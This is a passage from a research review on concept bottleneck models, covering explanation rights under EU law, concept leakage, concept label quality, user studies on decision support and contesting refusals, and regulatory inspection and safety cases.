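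The two kinds of oversight therefore depend on each other, and some legal scholars read European law as providing both. According to Nannini, the law professor Margot Kaminski holds that the GDPR creates layers of transparency, in which individuals receive meaningful information and regulators and outside experts get deeper access. Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri built on this in *Multi-layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR* (2020), arguing that an organisation's assessment of its whole system should also supply material for the explanations it gives to individuals. The same reasoning suits Article 86 of the AI Act, because an employer that has documented and tested its hiring software can better tell a rejected candidate the main elements of the decision.

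*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) finds a similar combination in other areas of European law. It reports that the Court of Justice required software that detects terrorist risks to come with explanations of both the whole system and individual results. *Enabling contestation*, which deals with AI in the courts, adds that the right to an explanation should shape how developers design a system, so that people can contest its output, and not be only a procedural step after the decision.

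Complaints and audits can also make each other more effective. If the rejected job applicant sends in her licence and the employer finds that its software did not recognise the abbreviation on her CV, an auditor can search for other CVs with the same abbreviation. The employer can then write to those applicants, most of whom would never have asked for an explanation.

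## Do the named concepts carry what the model actually uses?

A concept model's licence score may depend on parts of the CV that have nothing to do with licences. An auditor who uses the score to search for other applicants with a misread licence assumes that it doesn't. Suppose two candidates apply to the employer whose model scores relevant experience, the required licence and long career gaps. Neither holds the licence, and the model gives both the same values for the other two concepts, but their licence scores differ.

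| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the licence | No | No |
| Licence score | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Contribution of the licence (weight 2.0) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Everything else | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Total | −0.65 | 0.05 |
| Probability of being suitable | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The employer interviews people who score above 0.5, so it rejects A and invites B. It tells A that its system found little evidence of the required licence. A can't dispute this, because she has no licence. But B has none either, so the missing licence doesn't explain why the employer treated them differently.

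The difference may be harmless if, for example, B's CV mentions a course that usually leads to the licence, which would be some reason for a less certain score. But if the scores differ because of the candidates' postcodes, the number labelled "licence" includes information about postcodes, and the stated reason is false. In that case, A would have got an interview with B's postcode and no other change.

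### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concept values give about the outcome beyond what the true concepts give:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here y is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether a past candidate proved suitable. The true concepts are c, such as whether this person holds the licence, and ĉ are the model's predictions of them. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about y that remains for someone who knows the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is what remains for someone who also knows the predicted values. If the predicted values contained only information about the concepts, they would not reduce this uncertainty any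 further, and the leakage would be zero.

For example, suppose half of the past candidates with the same true concepts as A and B proved suitable. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. If the licence score lets someone predict each candidate's outcome with 80% confidence, the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

Engineers estimate this by training one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their errors. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mostly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the leakage fell, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for a real quantity of information. The measure is therefore better for comparing two versions of a model than for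 certifying one. It also requires the true concepts for every person in the sample, and it shows what information is available in the concept values but not how much of it the decision function uses.

### The experiments that exposed it

Researchers noticed leakage within a year of the first modern concept bottleneck models. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that joint training, which trains the concept predictor and the decision function together, puts information about the final answer into the part of the network before the concept layer. The obvious remedy was to train the concept predictor first, before it could learn anything about the decision.

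Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that predicted concept values can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They used pictures of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted concept values. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but the network was right 69% of the time.

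The extra information came from differences among the low values. A concept score depends on how closely an image resembles a 4, and some digits resemble a 4 more than others do. The scores therefore preserve part of the structure of the data, even if nobody intended it. A licence score can likewise preserve part of the structure of a set of CVs, even if the software that produced it wasn't trained on hiring decisions.

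In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested an incomplete list of concepts. They created artificial data with three independent yes-or-no properties, where the outcome was positive if at least two were present, and gave the model only two of the properties as concepts. Someone who knew the true values of those two could reach an AUC of 0.875, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two concept values also contained information about the third property. Its weights also made one of the named concepts look more important than it was. An employer that interviewed anyone meeting two of three requirements, but named only two of them in its model, could get the same result and would then give applicants the wrong reasons.

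The following year, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* reported that training the decision function on predicted probabilities instead of true concepts improves its predictions, but corrupts the concept values and makes human corrections less useful. The paper identifies an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of this leakage. So part of the accuracy that makes concept models look competitive may come from information outside their named concepts.

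### Yes-or-no concepts, separate training and extra channels

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to yes or no. A and B would both get 0 for the licence and a total of −0.85, and the employer would reject both. But rounding also removes genuine uncertainty, so an applicant whose CV gives some sign of a licence would get the same value as one whose CV gives none.

Rounding doesn't stop all leakage either. If the concept predictor raises the scores of people from certain postcodes to just above 0.5, they receive the full 2.0 points for a licence they don't have. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts contained more information about the digits than one would expect.

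Independent training goes further than training the concept predictor first, because the decision function is trained without the predicted values and so can't learn to exploit a postcode hidden in the licence score. Margeloiu and colleagues thought it might be the only method of the time to do everything they wanted from a concept model. But once the model is in use, the decision function receives predicted values. If these are soft, meaning anything between 0 and 1, the weight of 2.0 still multiplies B's 0.45, whatever produced it. Independent training has to be combined with rounding to prevent this, and the combination reduces accuracy.

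Other designers add an unnamed channel, hoping it will draw the extra information away from the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with their three properties, but the unnamed value did not consistently pick up the missing property and sometimes contained information about the two named ones. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that such channels make corrections less effective, and that an alternative, predicting the concepts one after another so that each can depend on the earlier ones, makes it harder to keep the concepts separate.

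### The information-bottleneck penalty

Galliamov and colleagues propose to change the training objective and leave the design of the model alone. Training then aims to maximise

$$I(Z;C)+I(C;Y)-\beta\,I(X;C)$$

where X is the input, Z the network's internal representation of it, C the predicted concepts and Y the outcome. The first two terms reward concept values that fit the internal representation and predict the outcome. The last term penalises information about the input in general, and β sets the size of the penalty.

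The table shows their results on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues also used. The leakage score measures how much each concept value reveals about the other concepts, beyond what the true labels reveal, and lower is better.

| Design | Species right | With penalty | Leakage score | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft values, joint training | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
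| Yes-or-no values, joint training | 65.0% | 65.5% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Yes-or-no values, independent training | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| One concept after another | 76.1% | 77.4% | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Concept embeddings | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Black box | 91.9% | | | |

The penalty improved accuracy in every row and cut the leakage score by more than half in the first row. The penalised models also improved steadily over a series of corrections, whereas the unpenalised, jointly trained model with soft values sometimes became less accurate partway through. On a dataset of everyday objects and animals, the penalty raised this model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the black box's 86.6%. On a third dataset, of animals, the penalty made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

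The penalty still leaves a good deal of leakage. In the model with soft values, a second score, for information spread across the whole set of concepts, fell only from 66 to 62. When the researchers removed the most useful half of the concepts, that model's first leakage score was 13.2 with the penalty and 16.3 without it. The penalty works best when the list of concepts is nearly complete, which is also when leakage is less of a problem.

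The objective also poses a problem for employers because it penalises information from the CV in general but rewards information that predicts the outcome. If past hiring favoured certain postcodes, the postcode predicts the outcome, and the penalty does not specifically push the model to drop it.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, though most researchers treat it as a defect. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance everything that will matter. If the decision depends on something missing from the list, a model without leakage will be inaccurate.

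The paper's main experiment used only 22 of the bird photographs' 112 attributes. A model trained independently, which limits leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%, and predicted the named concepts about as well as the first model.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the unnamed part of the representation must contain everything in the input that helps predict the outcome and is missing from the concepts. Second, the information about each named concept must be in the part that a human correction changes, so that correcting the licence value also corrects the information about the licence that the model uses. To encourage both, training also penalises every wrong decision the model makes when all its predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones.

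Some leaky models hardly responded to corrections without the extra penalty but responded well with it. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. With the penalty, the leaky model shared 4.3 of its top five with the model that limits leakage, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two copies of the model that limits leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct.

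Five large weights can match while 500 smaller ones decide the close cases, so matching weights are less reassuring about the reasons for a decision. Since one model was right on 73.3% of the pictures and the other on 47.6%, the two must have given different answers on at least a quarter of them. The unnamed values evidently matter, and an explanation that lists only named concepts omits them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but considers them useful, and points out that experts also explain only part of their reasoning.

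Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely define the word, so nobody can test their claim. For a rejected applicant, though, there is a definition anyone can test. If an employer gives a missing licence as the reason for treating A worse than B, then A and B should differ in whether they hold the licence. Here A and B don't differ in that respect, so the employer's reason fails the test.

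Information that is "benign" in this technical sense may also be unacceptable to an applicant or a court. For example, the first condition requires the model to keep information such as a postcode that predicts past hiring decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts and fairness legitimate but does not try to rebut them, saying that they concern neural networks in general. That is a fair limit for a paper about concept models, but an employer has to give true reasons whatever kind of network it uses.

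The defence does support keeping any unnamed information a model uses in a separate channel rather than inside the licence score. A separate channel can have its own line in the table, so a recruiter can see that unnamed factors lowered a candidate's score by 0.9 points and review the case by hand. The recruiter would have no warning if those points were hidden in the licence score.

### Labels for a whole class

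Even without leakage, a model's explanations would be false if its concepts didn't match their names. Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing what a concept means from training software to detect it, and the second step can fail without anyone noticing.

The named concepts may not carry what the model uses in the field's best-known dataset, a set of bird photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that Koh and colleagues' version of it assigns each species its own set of attributes. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same labels, even those where the wing or leg is out of sight. A network can score well on these labels by identifying the species and giving the attributes associated with it, without detecting the wing at all.

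Two studies looked for this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and that none of the maps for "leg colour" highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye often influenced the predictions, and that concepts as different as brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill had similar maps. These results are consistent with a network that recognises the bird as a whole, but they are suggestive at most, because saliency maps are post-hoc explanations and can mislead like any other.

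An employer could make the same mistake if it tried to save money by marking every past nurse as licensed instead of checking each old CV for a licence. The model would learn to detect nurses. A nurse whose licence had lapsed would get a high score, and a newly qualified applicant from another occupation would get a low one. The model would still look accurate because the employer's test data would have the same labels. Labelling each case separately, as *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) did for some of its chest X-ray models, would fix this, but the employer would have to pay for the checks it had tried to avoid.

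### Labels from vision-language models

Many newer concept models get their labels from a vision-language model, software trained on pictures together with text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones and found that their quality varied widely between datasets. On birds, 97% of the attributes that the best labeller marked as present were actually there, and it found 90% of all the attributes present. On photographs of celebrities, the best figures were 69% and 67%. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, the labeller the researchers judged best reached only 32% and 30%, perhaps because the labellers' training data contained few such pictures.

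The labellers in the study are no longer the best available, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The finding that a model can make good decisions with bad concepts is more lasting. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, gives the clearest figures. The table uses the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of accuracy just described and is 1 for a perfect model. The first two columns of figures describe a model trained entirely on machine labels.

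| Task | Decisions, machine labels | Concepts, machine labels | Concepts, all labels from people | Concepts, 340 examples labelled by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender of a celebrity | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Finding a red pill-shaped object | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Bird species | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Malignant or benign skin lesion | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

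On the celebrity photographs, the machine-labelled model predicted gender almost perfectly from attributes that it often got wrong. Anyone who looked only at its decisions would have trusted its reasons. A hiring model could likewise pick out the candidates recruiters liked while often getting their licences and career gaps wrong.

The last column shows the results of a repair that needs fairly few human labels. The vision-language model is often wrong about a single picture but better at identifying which pictures are similar, so Debole and colleagues used software to copy human labels from a few examples to similar pictures. They started with 40 labelled examples and added 60 at a time until they had 340, asking people to label the concepts for which the software's predictions were least certain. On the celebrity photographs, this meant labelling 1.4% of the training set. The concept values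 became much more accurate on all four tasks, and their confidence scores became more reliable. An employer with thousands of old CVs might be able to do something similar by checking a few hundred by hand, but the experiments covered only images.

### Concepts copied from a black box

Developers who find the concepts first and name them afterwards face a different problem. The method of Stammer and colleagues imitates a black box, including its shortcuts, so the explanation could be quite faithful and still describe a bad reason for a decision.

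The concept names are another source of error. For their text models, Stammer and colleagues had one language model describe each concept from the documents in which it was strongest. A second language model then used only that description to predict how strong the concept would be in other documents. The correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for medical abstracts, which means the descriptions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. A concept called "nursing experience" might respond to hospital names, shift work or typically female first names, and a rejected man could not tell from its name that it responded to first names.

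More careful naming tools test what a concept responds to by editing the input, for instance by changing an object's colour but not its shape. But Stammer and colleagues warn that even an accurately named concept can influence the decision for the wrong reason, because it happens to accompany the outcome in the training data.

### Testing a stated reason from outside

The most direct way for an outsider who can run the model to test the licence score is to edit CVs, which doesn't require understanding the network. Changing only the postcode should leave the score unchanged, and deleting the licence from a licence holder's CV should lower it. This test needs no information about the true concepts, but it can miss leakage through related details. For example, the name of a local school may still reveal the original postcode after the tester has changed the address.

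If the tester can find out who really holds the licence, they can replace the predicted values with the true ones and see how many decisions change. Some will change because of ordinary mistakes, so the tester also has to look for a pattern. Suppose that, among applicants without the licence, the average licence score is 0.12 in one group of postcodes and 0.40 in another. Random errors in a large sample would not produce this gap, and with a weight of 2.0 it gives applicants in the second group an average advantage of 0.56 points for a licence they don't have.

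*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests comparing the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts. A model that exceeds this limit must be getting information from somewhere else, as the odd-and-even network was at 69%. Staying below the limit is little evidence against leakage, because a model can leak information and still lose accuracy through other mistakes.

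A stricter version from Debole and colleagues' 2025 study starts with the concepts that should matter least and adds the others one by one. At each step, it measures how much better the concepts' predicted values predict the outcome than their true values do, then averages these differences on a scale from 0 to 1. On the celebrity photographs, training a concept model on human labels instead of machine labels reduced leakage from 0.99 to 0.41 but did not prevent it. Much of the remaining leakage was in "big lips" and "bald".

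*Language in a Bottle* (2022) checked whether concepts matched their names by showing people the ten images that a model ranked highest for a concept and asking how many of them showed it. This test takes little work, but it checks only the clearest cases. Candidates A and B had licence scores of 0.10 and 0.45, and a tester who looked at the ten highest scores would not have seen either. The sample should cover the whole range of scores, especially those close to where the decision changes.

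Most of these tests require a known true value. A tester can confirm a licence from a certificate or by calling the authority that issues it. But two recruiters may read the same CV and disagree about "relevant experience", which leaves the tester with no true value to compare with the model's 0.4. An employer that wants its reasons to pass such tests should choose concepts it can check against documents, and leave the others to a person.

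## Do people decide or contest better with these explanations?

Leaving a difficult concept to a person helps only if that person judges it well and notices when the model is wrong. In 2020, Koh and colleagues simulated corrections that were always right, but real people may overlook a wrong concept, or correct it and still reach the wrong answer.

### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total. In the first, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people each looked at ten photographs and chose between two species of sparrow. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

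The first group worked without help, and the second saw only a concept bottleneck model's answer. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The fourth could also switch each concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of every ten.

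| Help | Emails right | Sparrows right | Sparrows right when the model was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. On sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts were significantly better than none. But the groups that saw concepts did not do significantly better overall than the group that saw only the answer in either experiment.

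The best evidence for showing concepts comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the model's answer classified 55% of these emails correctly, while people who also saw the concepts classified 68% correctly. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). People with no help did about as well on these emails as people who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem only to have undone the harm of seeing a wrong answer. People who could also change the concepts saw the same information but did not do significantly better than the answer-only group, which is another reason to be cautious about the 68%.

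### The people who never changed a concept

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). The others mostly used the controls as intended. In the sparrow study, the group changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, the group changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the correct ones.

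Changing a concept was associated with better answers only on sparrows, where people were right 88% of the time when they had changed something and 79% when they had not. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The email concepts were harder to judge, and two researchers who labelled the items independently agreed on only 74% of them, compared with 90% of the sparrow concepts. In hiring, a required licence is easier to judge, more like a sparrow's striped chest, than "relevant experience", which is more like the email concept "operational tone".

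Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models can help people perform better than they would unaided or with only an answer. They think this is more likely if people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and actually use the controls. The claim that concept models improve on an answer alone depends heavily on people using the controls. Excluding people who never changed a concept raises accuracy in the sparrow group with changeable concepts from 83% to 86%, which is only just significantly better than the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049).

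Comparing people who tried the controls with the answer-only group has a self-selection problem. People who try the controls may be more careful than those who don't, and careful people would probably do better with any kind of help. The answer-only group had no controls to ignore, so it still includes its careless members.

The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, since the same exclusion brought no comparable gain on emails. That reply is less convincing given their supplementary figures, which show some gain on emails too. With everyone included, people who had help had 1.65 times the odds of classifying an email correctly as people without it, and the exclusion raised this ratio to 2.04. On sparrows, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. Care may simply help more when the concepts are easy to see.

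The sparrow study also lost many participants, as 196 of its 551 recruits failed an attention check, 130 of them in the group without help. The researchers assigned the first 400 recruits at random, but sent the last 151 to the groups that needed more people. Analysing only the first 400 did not change the results. But those who remained in the group without help may have been unusually attentive, in which case the study understates how much the model helped.

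### Doctors and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study that included experts. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten images showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless growth. They had a second opinion from a concept model that was right on 70% of the images, and all of them could adjust its concepts with sliders. The seven who did so were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference, and nobody worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

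Furby and colleagues also report that participants who adjusted no concepts agreed with the model 82% of the time, well above its accuracy, and interpret this as over-trust. When participants adjusted concepts, they agreed with the model's first answer only 66% of the time. But these percentages match 72 of 88 images and 21 of 32, so the comparison seems to be between images rather than doctors. Doctors are most likely to adjust concepts when they already disagree with the model, which could produce the same gap without any over-trust.

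In the second part of the study, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them concepts made their moves significantly more accurate than showing only the advice, but using the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy further. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them.

In both parts of the study, people's corrections usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's final answers. Koh and colleagues had found large improvements when they corrected concepts automatically. Furby and colleagues suggest that their models weighted the concepts differently from how people would. A recruiter who corrects one item on a CV therefore can't assume that the new score is better. Bogani and colleagues criticise the blackjack study for having only 13 people in each group and using sliders for facts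 that are either true or false.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had already examined whether readable models help people notice errors. In its experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, a simple sum with either two or eight features, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

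People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Although the formula showed this, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

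Two changes to the procedure seemed to help. In one experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

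The later studies of concept models did not find that explanations generally make people worse at noticing errors, and the result for misclassified emails suggests that explanations can help. This may be because the apartment formula described the model in general, whereas "time pressure" described the email on the screen, so people could check it by reading the email. None of these studies tested this possibility directly.

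### What legal experts made of a refusal

People who review decisions can look at the original documents, but someone refused a loan may have only the lender's letter. *The explanation dialogues* presented legal experts with a realistic case in which a black-box model had denied a customer credit. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's internal legal consultant, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

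Everyone saw a chart of the features that most influenced the model's decisions overall. The experts found it unclear and of little use for contesting a decision, since it didn't cover the customer's own case. They preferred explanations of individual decisions but disagreed about which kind was best.

A small majority of the experts thought that counterfactuals from the program DiCE would help a customer contest the refusal. One expert pointed out that the customer could check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. Another thought the explanation would make a customer happy by showing her how to improve her creditworthiness, but could not see how it would help her assess the risk of discrimination. The experts were evenly split on whether SHAP scores for the single decision would help her contest it, and most thought the scores could not show whether the refusal was lawful and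 fair. Reactions to LORE, a method that states the rule behind a decision and a rule that would reverse it, ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible".

Several experts had trouble reading the charts, including one who had "read a paper or two" on the subject. They asked for plain text, an overview of the system alongside the individual explanation, and reasons that would justify the decision, which Górski also demands. Their answers hardly changed when the researchers told them the model had wrongly classified the customer as high risk.

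The study describes well what lawyers look for, but only four of them assessed LORE and six assessed DiCE. The lawyers also only gave their opinions about whether a customer could contest the refusal, and nobody in the study tried to contest it.

### Imagining a refused loan

Experiments with ordinary people come closer to testing this. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation. The others got the points system of a readable model, SHAP-style scores for a black box, or two counterfactuals giving the loan amount and duration at which the black box would have approved them. Participants rated how well they could improve their application, then answered two questions that tested that ability and two about how other changes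 would affect the result.

| Explanation | Felt able to improve the application (1 to 7) | Right answers on improving it (out of 2) | Right answers on other changes (out of 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| SHAP-style scores | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

SHAP-style scores made people feel more able to improve their application but didn't make them significantly better at it. People who saw the scores were best at saying whether two facts had counted for or against them, with 1.52 right answers out of 2, compared with 1.36 for those who saw the points system and 1.06 for those who saw no explanation.

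The points system did best on improving the application, as advocates of readable models would expect, but the test favoured it. One correct answer was to ask for a larger loan, which few people would guess, and the points table showed this directly. Other questions were about changes to the applicant's property and earlier loans, which the counterfactuals did not mention. The experiment therefore shows which explanations contained the answers in a usable form, but it is weaker evidence of whether a points system helps people reason about a model. It also used a model with only six features.

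A second experiment in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested whether explanations lead people to object to discrimination. Half of the 800 participants imagined being a woman whom the algorithm had refused but would have accepted if she were a man. They knew that the algorithm used the applicant's sex.

Among people given no explanation, 58% wanted to contest this refusal, compared with 66% of those given SHAP-style scores, 55% of those given the points system and 37% of those given counterfactuals. None of these three groups differed significantly from the group given no explanation, but counterfactuals significantly reduced the share of people who wrote a critical comment, from 55% to 38%.

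The counterfactuals mentioned only the loan amount and duration, because an applicant can change those. They were true, but they drew attention away from the reason she had most cause to object to. John-Mathews argues that companies free to choose among explanations will pick the kind that provokes the least criticism. The points table openly gave women fewer points than men, yet people who saw it were no more likely to want to contest the decision than people who got no explanation, perhaps because an unexplained refusal is itself a reason to complain.

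Two other studies concern recourse, where people look for a way to reverse a refusal. In *GAM Coach* (2023), 41 American crowdworkers used an interactive tool to look for changes that would get a loan approved. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a pilot in which 12 people used two interfaces to try to reverse a fictional applicant's refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal argument that counterfactuals may be poor evidence for contesting a refusal.

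People do say they want explanations for this purpose. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw explanations as a way to find errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and to prepare an appeal. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) surveyed recent job applicants and found that they also strongly wanted explanations, although 44% would not pay anything for one.

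### Human oversight and the missing experiments

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret and override its output. An employer could give recruiters a screen with concepts they can change, but these studies suggest that many would never use the controls. The employer would learn more by mixing applications with known errors into the recruiters' normal work and counting how many they catch. It could also have recruiters judge some CVs before seeing the score, and flag unusual applications for them, as in the apartment experiments.

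Suppose a model wrongly sorts 200 of 1,000 applications. If recruiters saw only the model's answer and corrected 55% of its errors, as people did with emails, 90 mistakes would remain. If they also saw concepts and corrected 68%, as people did in that condition, 64 would remain. Having 26 fewer mistakes would be worthwhile, but recruiters who saw concepts would still miss almost a third of the errors and would also overturn some correct decisions. Nobody in these studies was a recruiter or loan officer, and people who review hundreds of cases a week may check less carefully than volunteers judging ten.

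Human involvement can also make a decision harder to contest. Huang and Grote point out that the applicant then needs to know both how the model produced its recommendation and how the person used it. None of the experiments with imagined refusals included a person using a model's recommendation.

The main gap is the lack of evidence about real applicants who challenge real decisions. These studies measure understanding, trust or the wish to complain, but not whether complaints succeed. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research and regulation focus on people not knowing why a decision went against them, and pay far less attention to other barriers, such as having no way to appeal. An applicant who understands the decision letter can still lose if nobody is required to read her reply.

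A lender could test this by sending refused applicants different kinds of letter at random and having staff recheck every refusal by hand. The best letter would help the largest number of wrongly refused applicants get their decisions reversed, without encouraging many hopeless complaints from the rest. The trial could include a letter based on a concept model, since the experiments with concept models tested only people helping to make decisions, not the people those decisions affect.

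## Do interpretable designs make AI systems easier to regulate?

A regulator who supervises hundreds of lenders or employers has tasks that an applicant reading one letter does not: writing rules that inspectors can check, inspecting systems, finding discrimination, reconstructing disputed decisions, and determining whether a system's supplier or user is responsible for a mistake. The table compares three designs on these tasks, assuming the regulator has access to the model.

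| Task | Black box with post-hoc explanations | Readable scorecard | Concept model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a checkable rule | Rules about inputs and results | Rules about every line | Rules about each concept and its weight |
| Inspect the system | Test it on samples | Read all of it | Read the last stage, test the first |
| Find discrimination | Compare results between groups | Compare results, then trace the gap to a line | The same, if the concepts match their names |
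| Reconstruct one decision | Needs the exact version and its inputs | Needs the scorecard and a few facts | Needs the logged concepts, and the exact version to explain them |
| Divide responsibility | Little help | Shows the criteria, not who supplied bad data | Can separate misreading from bad criteria |

### Writing rules and inspecting systems

An inspector can check every possible result of a short scorecard. The four-line lending scorecard with a pass mark of 60 has three bands on each line, so it distinguishes only 81 kinds of applicant and approves 24. One of the 24 has several recent late payments but reaches exactly 60 points with the best band on every other line. If a regulator had banned loans to people with repeated late payments, the inspector would find this one breach and could tell the lender which points to change.

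Nobody can list the decisions of a boosted-tree model with 23 features in this way. A regulator can still ban inputs, such as postcodes, or limit the share of wrong refusals in a sample. Post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for further rules. If a rule barred any single feature from accounting for more than a tenth of a refusal, a lender could bring a feature under the limit by choosing a different comparison group for SHAP.

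With a concept model, a regulator can set rules for each concept separately. It can require an employer to define "relevant experience" in writing, log its value for every applicant and test those values on CVs that people have checked. It can also ban a concept, and an inspector can confirm that the model no longer predicts it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) counts concept bottleneck models among the methods that let people control a model directly as well as describe what it does.

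### A safety argument built from concepts

The most detailed attempt to use concepts in this way comes from car safety. Carmakers have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, with evidence for each claim. Writing one for a neural network is difficult because its specification is little more than a set of labelled pictures.

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the German research organisation Fraunhofer, builds part of a safety case for software that recognises traffic signs. When the software detects a roadwork sign, the car hands control back to the driver, so missing one is dangerous. For an ordinary network, the researchers could require it to detect a minimum share of roadwork signs and to be right in a minimum share of its roadwork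 predictions. With a concept model, they could add four requirements, one each for detecting the sign's white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol.

The design also includes rules for the software to check while the car is driving. A sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, for instance, and at most one border colour. In one test picture, the model mistook a priority road sign for a no-entry sign after detecting no colour and no shape. This broke two rules, so the car could have rejected the answer.

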